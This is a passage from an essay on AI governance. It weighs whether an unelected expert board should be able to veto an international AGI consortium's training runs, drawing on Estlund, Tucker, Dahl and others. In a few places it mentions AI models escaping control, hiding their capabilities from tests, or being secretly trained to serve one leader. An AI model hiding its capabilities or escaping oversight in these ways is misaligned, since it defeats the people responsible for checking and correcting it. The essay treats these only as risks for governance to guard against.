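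Dahl's distinction complicates protecting the experts, because long terms and rules against dismissal stop governments from punishing them but also make it harder for voters to take the power back. One compromise would be for the veto to expire after ten years unless two-thirds of the members' parliaments renewed it. Governments could not revoke it during a dispute, and voters would get a say through their parliaments once a decade.

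The philosopher David Estlund objects to rule by experts even if the experts are wise. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the argument he rejects: political questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, and people who know the answers should rule, so the elite should rule. Many democrats deny that the answers or the elite exist, but Estlund denies that knowing the answers entitles anyone to rule. His objection is therefore harder to answer than theirs on AI safety, where some questions clearly have true answers and a few people know much more about them than everyone else.

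In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he points out that if being right were enough, the truth of Catholicism would give Catholics a right to rule. He thinks a claim to expertise can justify power only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept it, including many who are mistaken. They may refuse because experts can share some other trait that skews their judgement. AI safety already has this problem. In Field's survey, people who knew the safety concepts were also more worried about AI, and a reasonable citizen might suspect that they were worried before they learned the concepts.

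Estlund was debating the economist Bryan Caplan, who wanted people who understand economics to have more say. Caplan replied that majorities boss people around too, and in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) he adds that "because I know best" seems a better reason for doing so than "because there are more of us". Under the plans with weighted votes, delegates in an AGI consortium could not even give the second reason, because their power would depend largely on how much their governments had invested.

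In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund accepts that some bosses are legitimate. If asked what makes her a boss, a member of a safety board would have a decent answer if the members' parliaments had given her the job, limited it and kept the power to end it. Her knowledge would qualify her for the job, but her authority would come from the parliaments. *Authority and Expertise* supports a similar distinction. It limits claims that people must obey a decision because experts made it, but leaves designers of institutions free to take expertise into account. A safety veto would mostly bind the project's own staff and the governments that signed the treaty.

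An opinion poll could show whether citizens accept a binding expert veto, but only if it asked about the difficult case. Many people would probably agree that experts should be able to stop a dangerous AI system, but fewer might agree that experts from other countries should be able to stop a project the respondents' own government had approved while a rival country continued its own.

### Stopping is also a decision

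Supporters of a veto can reply that the power to block a project's actions is much smaller than the power to direct the project. A board that could only refuse training runs and deployments could not raise taxes, start a war or decide what a model was for.

But a veto can also cause deaths. Suppose a finished model would help doctors save 10,000 lives a year, and the experts withhold it for six months while engineers repair a fault. About 5,000 people die because of the delay. If releasing the faulty model has a 1% chance of killing a million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths, and the board is right to wait. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, and the delay kills five times as many people as it saves. The patients who die have no vote on which estimate the board accepts.

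A refusal also benefits some groups, such as rival companies and countries that would otherwise have fallen behind. Even if the board does not care about them, its decision still changes who gets rich and who is secure.

A power to refuse can also turn into a power to direct. In *Unelected Power*, Paul Tucker (2018) gives the example of American competition law, whose aims Congress left vague. Judges can rule only on cases brought to them, but they moved the whole field from the Harvard School's approach to the Chicago School's, which was more tolerant of large firms, without elected politicians ever making that choice. A safety board could do something similar by refusing every safety case that did not use its favourite method, until the engineers gave up on the others. The treaty could reduce this danger by requiring the board to state what evidence would change its mind and by letting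 the engineers choose how to produce it.

The better version of the reply is that a stop is easier to reverse. A model that escapes control may leave later voters with no choice, which is a democratic reason for caution as well as a safety reason. This argument is weaker when delay does permanent harm, as it would to the patients in the example or to a country under attack.

### The central bank comparison

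Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, examines when a democracy may hand power to officials it cannot vote out. He does not think expertise is a good enough reason to do so, because experts could publish their advice and let politicians decide. This is a strong argument for the Brussels plan's advisory boards.

Tucker thinks the best reason to insulate officials from politics is to hold a government to a policy it will be tempted to abandon, which is also the commitment argument for a safety veto. But he points out in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that governments have trouble keeping commitments in almost every field, so this reason alone could justify handing nearly everything to officials. He therefore adds other conditions, and Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints all seven. He wrote them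 for agencies such as central banks, and the last column applies them to a board that could stop training runs.

| Tucker's condition | Setting interest rates | Vetoing training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators can specify the goal | Yes, usually as low inflation | There is no agreed measure of safety |
| Public preferences are stable and concern a major social cost | Few people want high inflation | Nobody wants a catastrophe, but people disagree about what to give up to avoid one |
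| Governments struggle to commit to a policy | Yes | Yes |
| The tools work, and there are experts outside the agency | Mostly | A stop works on the consortium's own runs, but safety tests are unreliable and outsiders cannot see most results |
| Officials make no big choices about distribution, values or political power | Mostly | Hard to avoid |
| The legislature can oversee the agency | Yes | Several parliaments would have to, and much of the evidence is secret |
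| Officials care enough about their reputations to stick to the goal | Yes | Possibly |

Only the commitment condition is clearly met. The lack of a safety measure is the most serious problem, because the other forms of control depend on having one. Anyone can check monthly inflation figures to see whether a central bank is missing its target, but the only unmistakable sign that a safety board has failed is a disaster. A board instructed only to prevent disasters could succeed by refusing every run.

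A vague goal also makes appointments more important. Tucker wants objectives specific enough that politicians cannot change policy just by choosing whom to appoint. If the mandate were to keep AI safe, experts who worry about AI risk and experts who don't could both claim to be doing their job, so governments could steer the board through their nominations.

A safety board may have more in common with a central bank's supervision of commercial banks than with its setting of interest rates. Supervisors say they cannot publish what they know about a bank, so the public cannot judge their work until a bank fails. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and thinks it does not fit democratic values. A board that read classified safety cases would be in the same position, with far fewer failures to learn from.

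Reputation also disciplines the board's experts less than it does central bankers. A central banker gets credit for keeping inflation low, but an expert who stops a dangerous run can rarely prove that it was dangerous, and after a string of false alarms colleagues may see the board as timid. Members who care about their standing could then start approving runs they have doubts about. Publishing the results when engineers later rerun a failed test would at least let outsiders see some of the board's successes.

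Failing some of Tucker's tests does not by itself make an expert veto illegitimate, because existing agencies fail some of them too. Money and Banking argues that the US Federal Reserve falls short on several, especially in its work on preventing financial crises, but that the case for its independence is still compelling. However, Congress could change the Federal Reserve's goals with an ordinary law, while no single parliament could change the goals of a board created by treaty.

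The reasons for independence can also stop applying. In 2017 the economist Larry Summers told Tucker that central bank independence might no longer be justified in its existing form, because the main problem was now too little inflation rather than too much. Tucker disagreed, but he wants legislators to decide periodically whether to keep, change or abolish each agency's powers. A safety veto needs this review even more, because a rule written for the models of 2027 could be too strict or too lax a few years later.

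A safety board could meet Tucker's conditions on how to delegate more easily than his conditions on whether to delegate. It could have the equal votes, long and staggered terms, and appointments outside any single politician's control that he recommends. He also wants any political power to override an agency to be explicit in law and its use to be visible to the public, which supports an override with published reasons. When an emergency takes an agency to the limit of its powers, he wants elected politicians to decide whether to extend them. A safety board that thought a danger fell outside its mandate would therefore have to ask the governments for more authority. It could still order a temporary halt if the treaty had given it that power in advance.

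### Politicians set the limit, experts judge the model

For financial crises, where there is also no monthly figure to watch, Tucker proposes that politicians decide how resilient the banking system must be and officials then keep it that resilient. One way to express the standard, given in Money and Banking, is a limit on how often society should expect a severe crisis. For an AGI consortium, governments would choose an equivalent limit, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe per run, and experts would apply it. A board that refused every run would then be breaking its instructions.

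*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* traces the idea to a 1983 US National Research Council report that dealt mainly with hazardous chemicals. The Council wanted a clear line between estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it, partly because people trust an estimate less when they suspect someone adjusted it to justify a decision. It opposed putting the two jobs in separate offices, since the staff might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse goes further and proposes a team that would only estimate risk.

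When the experts disagree, the board's decision depends on how it combines their estimates as well as on who its members are. Suppose governments set the risk limit at 1%, and the five members of a board put the risk of a run at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 5% and 20%. These numbers are invented, but real estimates of catastrophic risk from AI differ this much.

| How the board reaches an answer | Answer | Does the run meet a 1% limit? | Lowest limit the run would meet |
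|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five estimates | 5.1% | No | 5.1% |
| Middle estimate | 0.5% | Yes | 0.5% |
| Four of the five must find the risk within the limit | Three do | No | 5% |

Switching from the middle estimate to either of the other methods has the same effect as making the limit ten times stricter. A parliament debating whether the limit should be 1% or 2% could therefore have less influence than whoever wrote the counting rule. Appointments would matter just as much. If a government replaced the member who said 20% with one who said 0.1%, four members would find the run within the limit, even though the model had not changed.

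It also matters whether the limit applies to each run or to all runs together. If the consortium did 20 runs that each just met a 1% limit, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18%. Politicians who want to limit the total risk to 1% therefore have to say so, and the experts then have to decide how much of that risk to allow on each run.

People also judge the same risk differently depending on its wording. Dahl describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them, and another had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the certain 200. When the researchers reworded the choice in logically equivalent terms, most people preferred the gamble, and sophisticated respondents switched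 as often as naive ones. A minister may therefore approve a model if she reads that it has a 99% chance of being safe, but refuse it if she reads that it has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The experts should have to give governments both versions.

Dahl thought the problem would remain even with better information. He imagined two strategies for preventing nuclear war. The first had a good chance of preventing it for ever, but nearly all Americans would die if it failed. The second was less likely to prevent war, but only about a quarter of Americans would die if it failed. No expert can say which is right, because the answer depends on how people feel about the worst case. Safety boards would face similar choices between a small chance of a total disaster and a larger chance of a limited one, and a single percentage limit would not help them choose.

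Governments could deal with part of this by defining the limit as a list of test results that would block release. The list might include a model helping non-specialists complete certain steps towards making a pathogen, or getting out of a test network. Experts are much more likely to agree on whether either has happened than on the probability of a catastrophe, and outsiders with access could check their findings. But the tests would go out of date, models may hide what they can do, and somebody would still have to decide which results were bad enough to list.

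A more complete answer is for the governments to decide in advance what happens when the experts disagree. Along with the risk limit, they would set how the experts' views are counted and whether a run stops or continues when there is doubt, because these are also judgements about how much risk to accept. The experts' job would be to estimate the risk and publish their disagreements as far as secrecy allowed. Their estimates would still involve some value judgements, but voters could at least blame a government for the rule that turned the estimates into a decision.

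### Remote delegates and people without a vote

Objections to unelected experts are less persuasive if the delegates who would replace them are also barely answerable to voters. Sterre van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025) draws on the political theorist Josiah Ober for a test of whether delegated power is democratic, which requires that citizens can remove their representatives, have a real choice between candidates and know enough to judge them.

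A state delegate does poorly on all three counts. A minister or official chooses her, usually without voters having any say over the candidates. Voters can remove her only by voting out the whole government, in an election where AGI may hardly come up. Much of what she votes on is secret. Still, a new government can replace its delegate immediately, which gives delegates an advantage over protected experts.

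A consortium would also give voters in different countries unequal weight. Under Forethought's draft treaty, about 340 million Americans would have 52% of the votes, and the roughly 420 million people in the other eight founding countries would have 15%. On average, each American would have more than four times the weight of each person in those eight countries, which include Britain, Germany and Japan. Giving each expert an equal vote would end that imbalance on safety questions, but it would not give anyone in those countries more control.

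Legislatures can approve a project's budget without agreeing to everything it does. Van Buuren makes this point about nuclear weapons, whose upkeep legislatures approve every year even though one or two people decide whether to use them. Leaders defend this arrangement by citing the need for speed, but she notes that speed is needed only for retaliation, when incoming missiles may leave only minutes to respond. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide on a nuclear first strike if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. A consortium would usually have weeks to consider a large training run, so it could not cite speed as a reason to exclude parliaments. A security-cleared committee from the members' parliaments could hear the experts and the delegates before a disputed run.

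More than nine in ten people live outside the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal, and an escaped model or an engineered pathogen could harm them too. Van Buuren concludes that no nuclear-armed state can govern its weapons democratically, because a nuclear war would also affect the rest of the world. The same reasoning counts against any AGI consortium with limited membership, whether delegates or experts control it. A national vote in favour of a risky training run does not give that nation a right to impose the risk on people in non-member countries such as Kenya.

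An expert veto on safety could protect people outside the member states without giving them a vote. A Dutch delegate acting on government instructions will think mainly about Dutch lives, whereas a treaty could require the experts to count every death equally. This would protect people abroad from reckless training runs, but it would not help them get the benefits of AGI. A country with few doctors might lose more from a delayed medical model than any member state, yet have no representative on the board.

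Outsiders could take part more directly in choosing the limit. Van Buuren lists citizens' assemblies among the ways people can share in decisions without relying on representatives. A consortium could convene an assembly with members drawn by lot from many countries, have it hear from experts who disagree, and ask it to recommend a tolerable risk to the governments. The governments could reject its recommendation, but they would then have to publicly set a looser limit than a group of ordinary people had thought acceptable.

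### A check on governments and a power of its own

A government that controlled AGI could use it to monitor opponents, break into their computers or replace officials who refused illegal orders. An independent body with a veto would make this harder. Tucker defends independent central banks on similar grounds. A president who could create money at will could in effect tax people without asking the legislature, so an independent central bank protects the legislature's right to decide on taxes. A safety board might similarly keep a leader from acquiring powers that no parliament had granted. On this view the veto protects parliaments, which suggests that the board should answer to them and not to heads of government.

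The experts would need the right mandate to do this. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would judge little beyond technical safety, and her proposal excludes the wider danger of concentrated power. A model that obeyed a president perfectly could pass such a review, and the board would then have no grounds to stop him from using it to help him ignore a court or cancel an election.

Part of the problem is technical. Experts can test whether developers have trained a model to secretly serve one person or government, whether it helps with plainly illegal requests from a head of state, and whether anyone can change its instructions without leaving a record. A treaty could make these tests part of every safety case. But machine-learning researchers are no better than other citizens at deciding whether a particular emergency order is lawful, and judges would be better at it than either.

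A board with a wider mandate would also be more dangerous. If a run needs four votes out of five, two people can keep a technology from everyone in the member countries, based on evidence that nobody else may read. They could trade their consent for favours, or come to believe that no government should have the technology and refuse every safety case regardless of its contents. One failure of guardian regimes, according to Dahl, is that none has found a satisfactory way to choose its guardians or remove bad ones.

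The experts could not do what Dahl's authoritarian rulers did, because they would have no police, budget or AI system of their own. If a corrupt board refused everything, the world would go without one project's models. Approving everything may be worse, since a leader seizing power could point to the signatures of independent scientists. The treaty therefore has to guard against bought approvals as carefully as against stubborn refusals. Requiring four of the five members to vote for an approval partly protects against bought ones.

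The consortium could limit the board's power by following Tucker's rule for agencies with several missions, which gives each mission its own committee, most of whose members sit on no other. A committee of technical experts could judge whether the consortium can control a model, and another, with judges among its members, could examine who would control the model and for what purpose. Neither could stop a training run on grounds assigned to the other. But a deployment would need approval from both, which would give any government that already objected to a single veto another reason not to join.
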